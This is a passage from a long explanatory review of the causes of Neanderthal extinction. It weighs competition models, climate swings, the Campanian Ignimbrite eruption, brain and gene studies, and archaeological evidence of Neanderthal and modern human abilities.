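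In simulations, Neanderthals died out across Europe in fewer than 2 per cent of runs unless modern humans spread in large numbers. Press accounts disagree about which runs this figure covers. Discover Magazine ties it to the effects of climate alone, and a Russian summary, *Вымирание неандертальцев*, says it refers to simulations without modern humans. Infobae instead reports that Neanderthals survived in 98 per cent of simulations in which modern human populations stayed small. That is a stronger claim, since it would mean that a modest number of modern humans did the Neanderthals almost no harm. The first reading is more likely because it appears in two accounts and fits the researchers' own comparison, quoted in Discover Magazine, between climate and the continent-wide extinction.

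On either reading, a share of runs depends on how many runs the researchers gave to each combination of settings, so it is not the probability that history went that way. According to the Russian summary, when birth rates were low, Neanderthals with high mobility died out in 16 per cent of runs and isolated ones in 98.2 per cent. The overall figure would be 57 per cent if the runs were split evenly between the two, but 24 per cent if there were nine mobile runs for every isolated one. The comparison between settings is therefore more informative than any overall percentage, and it indicates that contact between bands mattered a great deal.

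The earlier version of the study describes modern humans as raising the risk of extinction "without requiring a selective advantage", but the two populations were not equal in the model. Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026), which reports the university's announcement, gives modern humans potential population densities about 25 per cent higher than those of Neanderthals, especially in central and eastern Europe. The Russian summary gives an average of 35 per cent and attributes the difference to diet and lower energy needs. Supporting more people on the same land is a competitive advantage. If the two populations had identical needs, even the lower figure would be enough for modern humans to exclude Neanderthals completely.

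Modern humans may not have needed an advantage this large. The equations show how, even as equal competitors, they could have kept Neanderthals from resettling land abandoned during cold periods. If a = 1 and both carrying capacities are 100, Neanderthals have no room to grow in an area that already holds 100 modern humans, and whoever arrives first keeps it. Neanderthals retreated partly along the same routes that modern humans took, so modern humans were often closer to the empty land. After enough retreats, Neanderthals would hold only scattered refuges, each too small to be safe.

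The first groups of simulated modern humans in Europe also shrank back and disappeared before more lasting populations took hold. Groups that moved more and overlapped more with their neighbours had steadier numbers and mixed more often with Neanderthals. Modern human populations were larger where their bands were further apart, which the second Infobae article links to their spread over a wider area.

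The Russian summary puts modern humans at about 19.8 people per 100 square kilometres, which implies about 15 for Neanderthals. At that density, even 70,000 Neanderthals, the highest estimate, would fit into an area smaller than modern France. Either Neanderthals left most of their range empty or, more plausibly, the figure describes how many people the food supply could have supported, and the real density was far lower. This matters because two populations well below the limit of their food supply compete much less than the equations suggest, except over the best places.

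### What would tell the models apart

All of these models end with the Neanderthals gone, so the disappearance is not evidence for one model over another. Each model can show only that its assumptions are sufficient to produce that outcome. A 2 per cent difference in deaths could have been enough, and so could steady migration with no difference at all. Showing that a modelled process happened requires evidence about its assumptions, such as how many people migrated each century or how much the two groups' diets overlapped.

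Currie and Meneganzin add that researchers should not expect to find one factor that acted separately from the others. They treat a factor as part of an explanation if changing it would have changed the outcome, and population size clearly passes that test. But Neanderthal numbers were small partly because of the food available and the presence of rivals. Likewise, N falls in the equations only when K_N shrinks or S grows, so it makes little sense to ask whether numbers or competition caused the Neanderthals' decline.

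The models predict different orders of events. If neither population had an advantage, territory should have passed in both directions, at least while Neanderthals were still common. This may have happened at Grotte Mandrin, where Neanderthals returned after the possible modern human visit. A large and constant modern human advantage would make such a return unlikely. Later, territory in France and northern Spain seems to have passed only to modern humans, since the Protoaurignacian always lies above the Châtelperronian at sites that have both. This fits either a growing modern human advantage or unchanged abilities and a growing flow of migrants. Most sites would have that order anyway, because the Châtelperronian began earlier.

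## Climate instability and the Campanian Ignimbrite eruption

The number of people a valley could feed depended on the climate, which changed abruptly many times between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago. A cold phase could have reduced Neanderthal numbers in places that no modern human had reached and left land empty for modern humans to settle.

### Cold phases and the food chain

The clearest record of these changes comes from Greenland ice cores, whose chemistry varies with temperature. Temperatures there rose sharply within decades, then fell back over centuries or longer. Climate scientists call the abrupt warmings Dansgaard–Oeschger events, the mild phases interstadials and the cold phases stadials. During some stadials, huge numbers of icebergs drifted into the North Atlantic and melted, in what is called a Heinrich event. Banks and colleagues explain that the melting nearly shut down the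 Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. The sea cooled, and the climate and vegetation on land changed quickly.

In southern Europe, woodland and forest-steppe expanded during mild phases, and open steppe spread during cold ones. According to *High-resolution ecosystem changes pacing the millennial climate variability*, the steppe spread furthest during Heinrich events, though trees survived in some mountain areas that still got enough rain.

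Cold and drought slow plant growth, so the same land feeds fewer deer, horses and bison. Hominins then have less to hunt, and their food supply may shrink by a larger proportion than the herds do because other predators hunt the same animals. Suppose the herds in an area can lose 100 animals a year without shrinking, and lions, hyenas and wolves take 60 of them. If the cold reduces the 100 by a fifth, to 80, and the other predators still take 60, the hominins' share falls by half, from 40 to 20, at least until the other predators decline too.

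Cold phases often lasted for centuries, so a valley could lose its whole population without anyone starving, if bands moved away or raised slightly fewer children for twenty generations. Recovery depended on people returning when the climate improved.

### Empty layers in caves

Staubwasser, Drăgușin and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of climate change on the transition of Neanderthals to modern humans*, looked for cold phases in mineral deposits from two caves in the Romanian Carpathians. These deposits grow in thin layers whose proportions of heavier and lighter atoms vary with temperature and rainfall. They found severe cold and drought from 44,300 to 43,300 years ago and again from 40,800 to 40,200 years ago. At many sites across Europe, layers with few or no artefacts lie between the last Neanderthal tools and the first Aurignacian ones, and these layers date from the same two phases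 or from another cold phase between them. Staubwasser and colleagues proposed that cold repeatedly emptied parts of Europe of Neanderthals, and that modern humans resettled the land as the climate improved.

The explanation fits the sequence at many caves, but the match in time is weaker evidence than it looks. The two dated cold phases cover 1,600 of the 4,100 years between 44,300 and 40,200 years ago, so a gap in occupation would often overlap with a cold phase by chance. Radiocarbon dates for the gaps have margins of error of several hundred years or more, about as long as the cold phases. An empty layer shows only that nobody used that cave, and people may have camped elsewhere. The Associated Press (2018) reported doubts about whether modern humans had appeared when the study indicated, since some of the evidence was limited or disputed. Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in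 London thought the study made a good case that the climate had affected Neanderthals, but he thought other factors were also involved.

Modern humans lived through the same cold phases, so the theory must also explain why they returned and Neanderthals did not. Popular Archaeology's *Climate change and Neanderthal transition in Europe*, which reprints the journal's press release, suggests that diet made the difference. Neanderthals relied on meat from land animals, which may have become scarce, while modern humans also ate plants and food from rivers and the sea. But Neanderthals ate plants and seafood too, and researchers disagree about how much narrower their diet was.

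The best evidence that Neanderthals retreated without pressure from modern humans comes from central Spain. *Climate deteriorations and Neanderthal demise in interior Iberia* describes wind-blown dust that built up in the upper Tagus basin. Neanderthals left the interior about 42,000 years ago, during one of the driest periods of the last glacial, and the archaeological evidence indicates that modern humans played no part. That drought does not closely match a cold phase in the northern hemisphere, so conditions in Spain cannot always be inferred from records from Greenland or Romania.

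### Food supply and overlap by region

If food supply decided how long Neanderthals survived, they should have lasted longest where food was plentiful and reliable. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* tests this in 16 regions. The researchers used a climate simulation to estimate plant growth, and from that the mass of small, medium (20 to 300 kilograms) and large herbivores each region could support. Starting from 1,544 dates, they also estimated when Neanderthal tools disappeared and modern human tools appeared. The table covers six of these regions and uses only dates from material that people had evidently handled, such as cut-marked bone or hearth charcoal.

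| Region | Plant growth (kg per m² per year) | Variation in plant growth | Capacity for medium herbivores (kg per km² per year) | Neanderthal tools end (years ago) | Modern human tools begin (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Danube | 0.36 | 5% | 322 | 39,500 | 45,700 |
| Upper Danube | 0.32 | 11% | 272 | 40,000 | 43,300 |
| Rhône basin | 0.31 | 12% | 365 | 40,500 | 43,000 |
| Carpathians | 0.26 | 18% | 176 | 45,900 | 42,200 |
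| Mediterranean Balkans | 0.16 | 10% | 168 | 44,900 | 39,300 |
| Britain | 0.20 | 42% | 104 | 43,400 | 36,200 |

In four of the 16 regions, including the last three in the table, Neanderthal tools ended before modern human ones appeared. Plant growth in those four averaged 27 per cent less than elsewhere, and the carrying capacity for medium-sized herbivores was 41 per cent lower. Across all the regions, Neanderthals lasted longer where there was more food for medium-sized herbivores, and the two populations overlapped for longer where small and medium-sized herbivores could thrive. Large herbivores made no difference to the overlap, perhaps because predators hunt them less.

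The pattern held when the researchers changed the dating method and when they left out the disputed Châtelperronian and Uluzzian tools. But the length of each overlap is uncertain. With a less strict choice of dates, the overlap in the Rhône basin grows from about 2,400 to 9,500 years. Including the finds at Ranis would also make the short overlap in northern Europe a long one, though the region was only moderately productive.

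The researchers caution that a correlation does not show that herbivore numbers caused the disappearance. Neanderthals lasted longest in the richest regions, and the arrival of modern humans, which came earliest in many of those regions, did not cause a quick collapse there. Poor land may explain why Neanderthals vanished early from the Carpathians, but it cannot explain why they eventually vanished from the Danube and the Rhône.

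Cold did not always drive Neanderthals onto worse land. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* estimates that Mediterranean Iberia could support more medium-sized herbivores than the wetter north during cold phases, and about as many during mild ones.

### Simulating climate and competition together

Climate and competition are easier to separate in a simulation, where researchers can change one and hold the other constant. The climate physicist Axel Timmermann did this in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*. His model, which also included interbreeding, produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were much better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food. According to his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, Timmermann concluded that the Neanderthals' disappearance was "the first major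 extinction caused by our own species".

That conclusion is stronger than the model can support. Timmermann varied how efficiently modern humans used food until the result matched the archaeological dates, rather than measuring each population's efficiency. Any cause missing from the model could therefore have made the necessary advantage look larger. The model also lacked large animals, which his team planned to add along with a more realistic climate. Vidal-Cordasco's team later simulated Europe with herbivores included, and also found that climate alone rarely eliminated Neanderthals everywhere.

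Direct competition with modern humans may have had little to do with the Neanderthals' disappearance from much of Iberia. According to the University of Cologne, Yaping Shao and colleagues simulated settlement and movement on the peninsula between about 50,000 and 38,000 years ago, and the two populations seldom met in the simulations. An earlier study, *Neanderthal to Anatomically Modern Human Transition*, used climate data and the locations of archaeological sites to estimate where each population could have lived, and also found that they were unlikely to have coexisted over large areas.

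### The eruption near Naples

About 40,000 years ago, a volcano in the Phlegraean Fields, near Naples, had Europe's largest eruption of the past 200,000 years. Geologists call it the Campanian Ignimbrite, after the rock formed by its flows of hot ash and gas. Marti, Folch and colleagues (2016), in *Reconstructing the plinian and co-ignimbrite sources of large volcanic eruptions*, estimated that it lasted about 23 hours. During the first four hours, a column of ash rose 44 kilometres. The column then collapsed into flows along the ground, which sent up more clouds of fine ash for about 19 hours. In all, some 208 cubic kilometres of ash fell, covering about 3 million square kilometres to a depth of at least half a centimetre. Most of it fell to the east and north-east, as far as Russia.

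Sulphur affects the climate more than ash does, because it forms droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight. Marti and colleagues estimated that the eruption released 168 to 178 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about three times as much as Tambora in 1815, the largest eruption in recorded history. *Campanian Ignimbrite volcanism, climate, and the final decline of the Neanderthals* (Black, Neely and Manga, 2015) reports simulations with 50 and 200 million tonnes, in which peak cooling and acid fallout lasted one to two years. Western Europe cooled by an average of 2 to 4 degrees Celsius in the first simulated year, and eastern Europe by perhaps 6 to 9 degrees.

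Each year, cooling of this kind falls to about 37 per cent of its strength the year before. Even 9 degrees of cooling would shrink to 3.3 degrees after one year, 1.2 after two and less than a tenth of a degree after five. Marti and colleagues expected plants and animals to recover within about ten years in most places away from the volcano. Two failed hunting seasons could have killed a band of 20 people, but neighbouring bands could have resettled its land unless they had suffered as badly. The most intense cooling was also outside the main areas where hominins lived.

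### Ash as a time marker

The eruption matters to archaeologists partly because its ash fell over a wide area at almost the same time. Far from Naples, the layer is often too thin to see, but researchers can extract shards of volcanic glass from the sediment and match their chemistry to the eruption. Anything beneath the shards is older than the eruption and anything above them is younger, provided the layers have not shifted. Researchers can then compare layers in a Balkan cave with those in an Italian lake without relying on the accuracy of radiocarbon dates.

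Radiocarbon dates can be misleading at this age. Giaccio, Hajdas and colleagues (2017), in *High-precision 14C and 40Ar/39Ar dating of the Campanian Ignimbrite (Y-5)*, dated crystals from the eruption to 39,850 ± 140 years ago, about 550 years earlier than the previous figure. They also radiocarbon-dated a tree branch charred by the eruption, and the calibration curve then in use put it at 39,000 to 38,500 years ago, roughly a thousand years too late. An error that large could place an event after a cold phase when it happened before it.

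Lowe, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Volcanic ash layers illuminate the resilience of Neanderthals and early modern humans*, used these shards to link archaeological sites to climate records. According to a summary on Dienekes's blog (2012), the ash lay above the change from Neanderthal to modern human tools at all four of their central European sites. Lowe and colleagues concluded that neither the eruption nor the accompanying cold had lasting effects on either population, and that modern humans were a greater threat to Neanderthals than natural disasters were.

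The eruption cannot have caused the replacement at those four sites, because the ash fell after the replacement had happened. The ash does not rule out the cold phases of 44,300 to 43,300 and 40,800 to 40,200 years ago as causes, because they ended before it fell. Clive Finlayson, who has long argued for a climatic explanation, objected in Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?* that the study had treated competition as the default once it found no effect from the disaster. He added that nobody knows how many people lived at the sites before and after the eruption, or whether later occupants had moved in from elsewhere.

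### The case for a larger effect

Fitzsimmons, Hambach and colleagues (2013), in *The Campanian Ignimbrite Eruption*, found ash up to a metre thick at Urluia in southeastern Romania, 1,200 kilometres from the volcano. This was as much as twenty times the depth an earlier model had predicted. Plant imprints and the escape burrows of invertebrates showed that the ash had settled quickly. Fitzsimmons and colleagues argued that the eruption had been larger than previously thought. Fine ash can damage the lungs, and animals that eat contaminated plants can suffer fluoride poisoning, so hunters could have lost their prey even where the climate barely changed.

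Some archaeological evidence supports them. People abandoned sites in southern Italy for centuries or longer after the eruption, and at Crvena Stijena in Montenegro a thick layer of ash separates Middle from Upper Palaeolithic tools. But Fitzsimmons and colleagues found no archaeological remains with the Urluia ash and knew of too few well-dated sites in eastern Europe to estimate how many people were affected.

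The ash at Urluia was also deepest in a hollow and thinned upslope, so a metre is not typical of the region. Marti and colleagues included measurements from southeastern Romania in one of their reconstructions and still estimated about 211 cubic kilometres of ash. Their main estimate was 15 per cent lower than the earlier model's. Local deposits can therefore be much thicker than predicted even if the eruption was no larger than estimated.

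Giaccio and colleagues made a different case for the eruption's importance, suggesting that it and the Heinrich event that began around the same time had forced people to change how they lived. The Uluzzian and Protoaurignacian traditions ended at about the time of the eruption, even at sites without its ash. *A pre-Campanian Ignimbrite techno-cultural shift in the Aurignacian sequence* reports that toolmaking at Castelcivita in southern Italy had already changed before the ash fell, which weakens their explanation. If Giaccio and colleagues are right, the people forced to change were mostly modern humans, who probably made both Uluzzian and Protoaurignacian tools. The directly dated Neanderthals of France and Belgium had disappeared by about 40,460 years ago, some 600 years before the eruption.

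Marti and colleagues suggested that the eruption might have helped the last Neanderthals. Ash could have made up to 30 per cent of Europe's habitable land temporarily unusable and delayed the westward spread of modern humans, leaving Neanderthals in southwestern Europe undisturbed for longer. Their argument depends on Neanderthals surviving in Iberia well after the eruption, and the evidence for that is now weak.

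### The weakened magnetic field

Another proposed disaster is the Laschamp excursion, when the Earth's magnetic field weakened sharply around 42,000 to 41,000 years ago. Alan Cooper and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that extra radiation from space damaged the ozone layer, disrupted the climate and contributed to extinctions, including that of the Neanderthals. The timing is suggestive, but Neanderthals had already disappeared from some regions by then, and modern humans lived through the same event. The excursion also affected radiocarbon dates, but this is not evidence that it harmed anyone.

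### Why earlier cold phases had not been fatal

Neanderthals had remained in Europe through several major glacial periods and lived in environments from temperate grassland to tundra, according to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that, around the time they disappeared, the area with a suitable climate for them was about as large as it had been 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, when they survived. The area was smallest, at 2.7 million square kilometres, about 31,000 years ago, long after they had gone.

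Those who favor a climatic cause can reply that the Neanderthal population was weaker this time. Suitable land had shrunk with each climate cycle since the last interglacial, more than 115,000 years ago, and it never regained its earlier extent in the mild phases after 60,000 years ago. Black told Live Science that Neanderthal numbers had been falling well before the eruption, and that if only a few scattered populations were left, it would be hard to tell what caused their final extinction.

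Scattering matters because Neanderthals in many separate refuges would be less likely to all die out in a cold phase. If each refuge independently had an even chance of losing all its people, the chance of losing every refuge would be about one in a thousand with ten refuges and one in eight with three. The real risk would be higher in both cases because a continent-wide cold phase would strike many refuges at once.

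The reply is therefore plausible, but it must explain why Neanderthals had fewer refuges, or less chance of spreading from them, than before. Climate explains only part of this, because the amount of suitable land was similar 65,000 years ago. Survivors from southwestern France probably resettled the continent after the cold phase around that time. When severe cold returned 40,800 years ago, people making Protoaurignacian tools had already lived in southern France and northern Spain for more than a thousand years.

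## Whether modern humans had a cognitive advantage

Modern humans may have replaced Neanderthals because they were more intelligent. A population that plans better or invents more can get more food from the same land, which would explain the higher carrying capacity assumed in several of the models. For this explanation to hold, the advantage must have been genetic, because a skill that a Neanderthal child could have learned in a modern human family is cultural. Modern humans must also have had the advantage before they met Neanderthals, and it must have been large enough to affect how many of their children survived.

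These conditions are hard to meet together. Neanderthals survived their encounters with modern humans more than 100,000 years ago, so a decisive advantage should have appeared later. According to *Neandertal Demise*, the archaeologist Richard Klein attributes the main spread out of Africa to a mutation that completed the development of the modern brain. But the ancestors of some southern African hunter-gatherers, who have the same mental abilities as everyone else, separated from those of other people well over 100,000 years ago. If the mutation is older than that separation, the people of Skhul and Qafzeh probably had it too, and they did not last. If it is younger, interbreeding must have carried it into every living population.

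### Brain size and shape

Neanderthal brains were at least as large as those of living people, but their braincases were longer and lower. Brains do not fossilise, so researchers infer their shape from the inner surface of the skull. Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, also tried to estimate the size of individual parts of the brain. They averaged brain scans of 1,185 living people, calculated how the average braincase would have to stretch and shrink to fit a fossil skull, and applied the same changes to the average brain.

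The biggest difference was in the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain, helps control movement and contributes to language and memory. In four Neanderthals, its volume averaged 12.7 per cent of the volume of the cerebrum, the main part of the brain. The average was 13.5 per cent in four early modern humans and 13.6 per cent in living people. The table shows the team's volumes for the eight fossils and the percentages calculated from them.

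| Skull | Population | Cerebrum (cm³) | Cerebellum (cm³) | Cerebellum as a percentage of cerebrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 | Neanderthal | 1,304 | 182 | 14.0 |
| La Ferrassie 1 | Neanderthal | 1,268 | 166 | 13.1 |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 | Neanderthal | 1,159 | 140 | 12.1 |
| Forbes' Quarry 1 | Neanderthal | 912 | 106 | 11.6 |
| Skhul 5 | Modern human | 1,053 | 146 | 13.9 |
| Qafzeh 9 | Modern human | 1,075 | 147 | 13.7 |
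| Mladeč 1 | Modern human | 1,205 | 165 | 13.7 |
| Cro-Magnon 1 | Modern human | 1,208 | 156 | 12.9 |

The highest of the eight figures is from a Neanderthal, Amud 1 from Israel, and the difference between the averages comes mostly from two skulls. The method also treats a Neanderthal brain as a modern brain in a different shape, so it cannot detect differences in how the parts were connected. The Neanderthals' cerebellum seemed to be smaller on the right side, but the team warned that damage to the skulls might explain this. The people of Skhul and Qafzeh already had a cerebellum of modern proportions, so those proportions cannot explain why later modern humans succeeded where they had failed.

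Kochiyama and colleagues also compared cerebellum size with test scores in about 1,100 living people. People with a larger cerebellum for their brain size did slightly better on tests of attention, mental flexibility, language and memory, though not of processing speed. The link was strongest for attention, but even there cerebellum size accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

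Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, compared the reported differences with those between living populations, using the same kind of reconstruction on brain scans from the United States and China. The samples were 100 Americans of European ancestry and 100 Han Chinese, according to Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*. In 9 of 13 brain regions, the two groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals did from early modern humans. Researchers do not consider such differences between living populations evolutionarily important. Schoenemann and colleagues estimated that the Neanderthals' brain anatomy predicts a cognitive difference of at most 0.14 standard deviations.

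The estimated difference is about two points on an IQ scale. A randomly chosen modern human would score higher than a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54 times in 100. The estimate covers only what brain shape can predict, and brain shape predicts little even among living people. It therefore removes one reason to think that Neanderthals were less intelligent, but does not rule out that they were.

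Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 reconstruction, replied in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. In principle, a slight difference in survival can be enough for one population to replace another, but Ogihara would also have to show that a slightly higher score led to more surviving children.

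Small differences in average ability matter more if only exceptional people made inventions. With a gap of 0.14 standard deviations, a Neanderthal population would have about 30 per cent fewer people at the level of the top 2.3 per cent of modern humans than a modern human population of the same size. However, a modern human population 40 per cent larger than the Neanderthal one would have had the same lead in exceptional people without any difference in ability.

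### The TKTL1 and NOVA1 genes

Only a few proteins differ between nearly all living people and Neanderthals, and biologists can test them one at a time. The best known is TKTL1, in which modern humans have the amino acid arginine at a position where Neanderthals had lysine. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (2022), Anneline Pinson and colleagues added each version to the developing brains of mice and ferrets. Only the modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, cells that produce most of the neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

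The team then edited human stem cells to carry the Neanderthal version of TKTL1 and grew them into organoids, small clumps of tissue that mimic early brain development. These organoids had fewer basal radial glia and neurons than those with the modern version, according to MPI-CBG's *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals* (2022). Because TKTL1 is most active in the frontal lobe, the researchers concluded that modern humans produce more neurons there than Neanderthals did.

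Some living people carry the Neanderthal version of TKTL1. Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) based their objection on this in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*. Between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent of living people carry it, according to Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*. That would be millions of people. Pinson, Maricic and Zeberg (2023) replied in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"* that they already knew about these carriers, who have no obvious abnormalities. They said they had shown an effect on the developing brain, and that what it means for adults is a separate question.

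In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (2025), Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues searched the UK Biobank, a database of health and genetic information from about half a million volunteers, and found 62 carriers of the archaic version of TKTL1. The gene is on the X chromosome, of which men have only one copy, so the 16 male carriers had no modern version. One woman also had none, because she had inherited two archaic copies. The researchers had brain scans for five unrelated carriers and compared them with scans of 2,145 similar people who had only the modern version. Most of the carriers' frontal lobe measurements fell within the middle half of the comparison group's range. Four of the nine male carriers whose education the researchers examined had a degree.

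Five brain scans and nine men are too few to rule out a modest effect. They still weaken the claim that TKTL1 made modern humans cleverer, because the laboratory results had suggested a large effect. The carriers' other genes might compensate for the old variant, whereas Neanderthals had old variants throughout their genomes. But the organoids also had a modern genome apart from the one edited gene, so they were no better a model of a Neanderthal brain.

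In a 2021 paper, researchers reported that organoids with the Neanderthal version of a second gene, NOVA1, were smaller and rougher than those with the modern version. *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models* adds that 277 genes differed in activity between the two. Maricic, Helmbrecht and colleagues challenged the paper that year in *Comment on “Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids”*. *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust* describes a later test that repeated the edit with the published materials and with a more precise method. The published materials left 69 per cent of the edited cell lines with the wrong number of copies of the gene, compared with 3 per cent for the more precise method. When the edit was made with the more precise method, the Neanderthal version changed neither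 the size nor the shape of the organoids.

Tajima and colleagues gave mice the modern human version of NOVA1 instead of using organoids. The mice developed normally, and the protein bound to the same RNA as before. But it changed how cells cut and joined some RNA messages, including ones involved in making sounds, and both pups and adults called differently. The researchers suggest the variant may have contributed to spoken language. All but six of 650,058 human sequences in one database have it, which fits the idea that natural selection favoured it.

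But a change in mouse calls is weak evidence about speech, because mice do not learn words. Geneticists once thought two changes in FOXP2, another gene involved in speech, were unique to modern humans, but later found them in Neanderthals. The statistical evidence for selection on NOVA1 is also modest. Even if the variant helped, Tajima and colleagues think it spread before living populations separated, so the first modern humans to leave Africa probably had it.

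Researchers can also study the Neanderthal DNA that living people have inherited. Lab Manager's *Neandertal Genes Give Clues to Human Brain Evolution* describes a study of about 4,500 people in which Philipp Gunz, Amanda Tilot and colleagues found Neanderthal fragments associated with a slightly less rounded braincase. In November 2026, Hashemi's *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size* reported that a variant carried by about 20 per cent of people with European ancestry is associated with a smaller occipital lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision. Kochiyama and colleagues found that this region was larger in Neanderthals, so a single inherited variant need not reproduce a Neanderthal trait.

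### Working memory and glue

Thomas Wynn, an archaeologist, and Frederick Coolidge, a psychologist, base their case on behaviour. They think modern humans inherited a larger working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. In their account, Neanderthals became experts at difficult skills through long practice, as craftsmen do, and were good at recognising familiar situations, but modern humans were better at planning for events they could not see and combining familiar things in new ways. It is easy to overstate how far apart the two sides are. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *Author Correction*, withdrew a passage in their survey that said Wynn's group had claimed that the sophistication of modern humans "markedly exceeded" that of Neanderthals.

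One of Wynn and Coolidge's examples is glue. About 70,000 years ago, people in South Africa fixed stone points to shafts with a glue that experiments suggest was a mixture of plant gum, beeswax and powdered ochre. They had to dry it carefully beside a fire, keeping track of several ingredients and the heat at once. Wynn and Coolidge believed that Neanderthals used only natural glues.

In *Neandertal Demise*, Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks point out that Neanderthals made birch pitch, which does not occur naturally. Two stone flakes from Campitello in Italy, about 200,000 years old, were still partly covered in it. A piece from Königsaue in Germany, about 80,000 years old, bears a fingerprint and the imprints of a stone tool and a wooden handle. Villa and Roebroeks thought making pitch required heating bark to 340–400 °C without air, which is difficult without pottery.

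Later experiments weakened that argument and then partly restored it. In 2019, Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed that pitch also collects on stones beside birch bark burning in the open air, where anyone could have noticed it and scraped it off. In 2023, Schmidt's team compared the chemistry of the Königsaue pitch with that of pitch made in several ways and concluded that Neanderthals had made it underground, with little air. Another study found that tools from Le Moustier in France had grips of bitumen mixed with ochre. If Neanderthals made those grips, they mixed adhesives as modern humans did, and glue no longer distinguishes the two populations.

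### What Neanderthals made

Neanderthals used fire, but some archaeologists doubted that they could light it, because several French caves contain fewer traces of fire from cold periods than from warm ones. In December 2025, researchers reported evidence of fire-making about 400,000 years ago at Barnham in eastern England. They found repeatedly heated clay, hand axes cracked by heat and two pieces of iron pyrite, which gives off sparks when struck against flint. Pyrite is rare in the area, so people probably brought it there. The site has yielded no human bones, but early Neanderthals are its most likely inhabitants.

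Neanderthals also made string. A 6-millimetre fragment survived on a stone flake at Abri du Maras in France, in a layer between about 52,000 and 41,000 years old. Its makers had twisted three bundles of bark fibre in one direction and then wound them together in the other, which keeps the string from unravelling. They would have had to keep track of the twists and the direction of each step. Making string fits Wynn and Coolidge's idea of practised skill, but it also requires some of the planning they associate with modern humans.

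At Bruniquel Cave in south-western France, people broke off about 400 pieces of stalagmite and arranged them in rings more than 300 metres from the entrance. Mineral growth on the rings dates them to about 176,500 years ago, when Neanderthals were the only people known in Europe. The builders needed artificial light to work there, and the pieces together weigh about two tonnes, so several people probably cooperated. Nobody knows what the rings were for.

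Evidence that Neanderthals made decorations has also accumulated. At Krapina in Croatia, they cut the talons from eagles' feet about 130,000 years ago, perhaps to wear as ornaments. *On the antiquity of language* describes perforated shells from Spain, with ochre brought from some distance away, that date to about 50,000 years ago, before modern humans are known there. *A decorated raven bone from the Zaskalnaya VI (Kolosovskaya) Neanderthal site, Crimea* describes a bone with seven notches, two of which the maker seems to have added to even out the spacing. In 2025, researchers described a piece of ochre from a neighbouring Crimean site that someone had repeatedly sharpened to a point, like a crayon. The most elaborate ornaments attributed to Neanderthals are Châtelperronian, but researchers dispute whether Neanderthals made them.

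The most contested evidence is cave art. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues used the uranium-series method to date mineral crusts on paintings in three Spanish caves. A crust on top of a painting must be younger than the painting, so its age is a minimum for the painting. They dated a red line in La Pasiega to more than 64,800 years ago, some 20,000 years before the earliest accepted modern humans in Spain. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of a crust and make it look too old, and that some crusts might not cover the paint. Hoffmann's team had dated successive layers of crust and found older layers closer to the wall, as expected in undisturbed crust. This makes the result credible, but the minimum age at La Pasiega depends on a single sample.

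There is less doubt about the finger marks on the walls of La Roche-Cotard, a cave in France. Sediment sealed the cave about 57,000 years ago or earlier, and its stone tools are all Mousterian. The marks are deliberate but abstract, and no painting or engraving of an animal is securely attributed to Neanderthals.

### What modern humans made, and when

Modern humans made many things that have not been found at any Neanderthal site. They carved figures of people and animals from mammoth ivory in southern Germany about 40,000 years ago, and made flutes there from bird bone and ivory. They also made eyed needles, which let them sew close-fitting clothes. But the oldest accepted needles, from Siberia, are about 40,000 years old, and needles appear in western Europe only some 15,000 years later. Warmer clothing may have given modern humans an advantage, but they outlasted the Neanderthals of France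 before needles appeared there.

Weapons are a better candidate because some are old enough. Neanderthals made wooden spears, including those from Schöningen in Germany that a 2025 study redated to about 200,000 years ago. In experiments, trained javelin throwers hit targets up to 20 metres away with copies of one. A bow lets a hunter shoot from further away. In 2014, Villa and Roebroeks found no solid evidence that people in South Africa had bows before 60,000 years ago. In January 2026, Sven Isaksson and colleagues reported traces of plant poison on small stone tips from Umhlatuzana in South Africa. The tips are about 60,000 years old, and the team interprets them as arrowheads. Poison acts slowly, so hunters would have had to plan to track a wounded animal, as Wynn and Coolidge's theory predicts. However, Villa and Roebroeks had excluded the site's tools from their 2014 comparison because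 they considered the order of its layers uncertain.

Laure Metz and colleagues argued in 2023 that tiny points from the Neronian layer at Grotte Mandrin in France were arrowheads too. If so, modern humans had brought bows to Europe by about 54,000 years ago. But Neanderthals later lived at the shelter again, so having bows did not guarantee that modern humans would stay.

### How to read the differences

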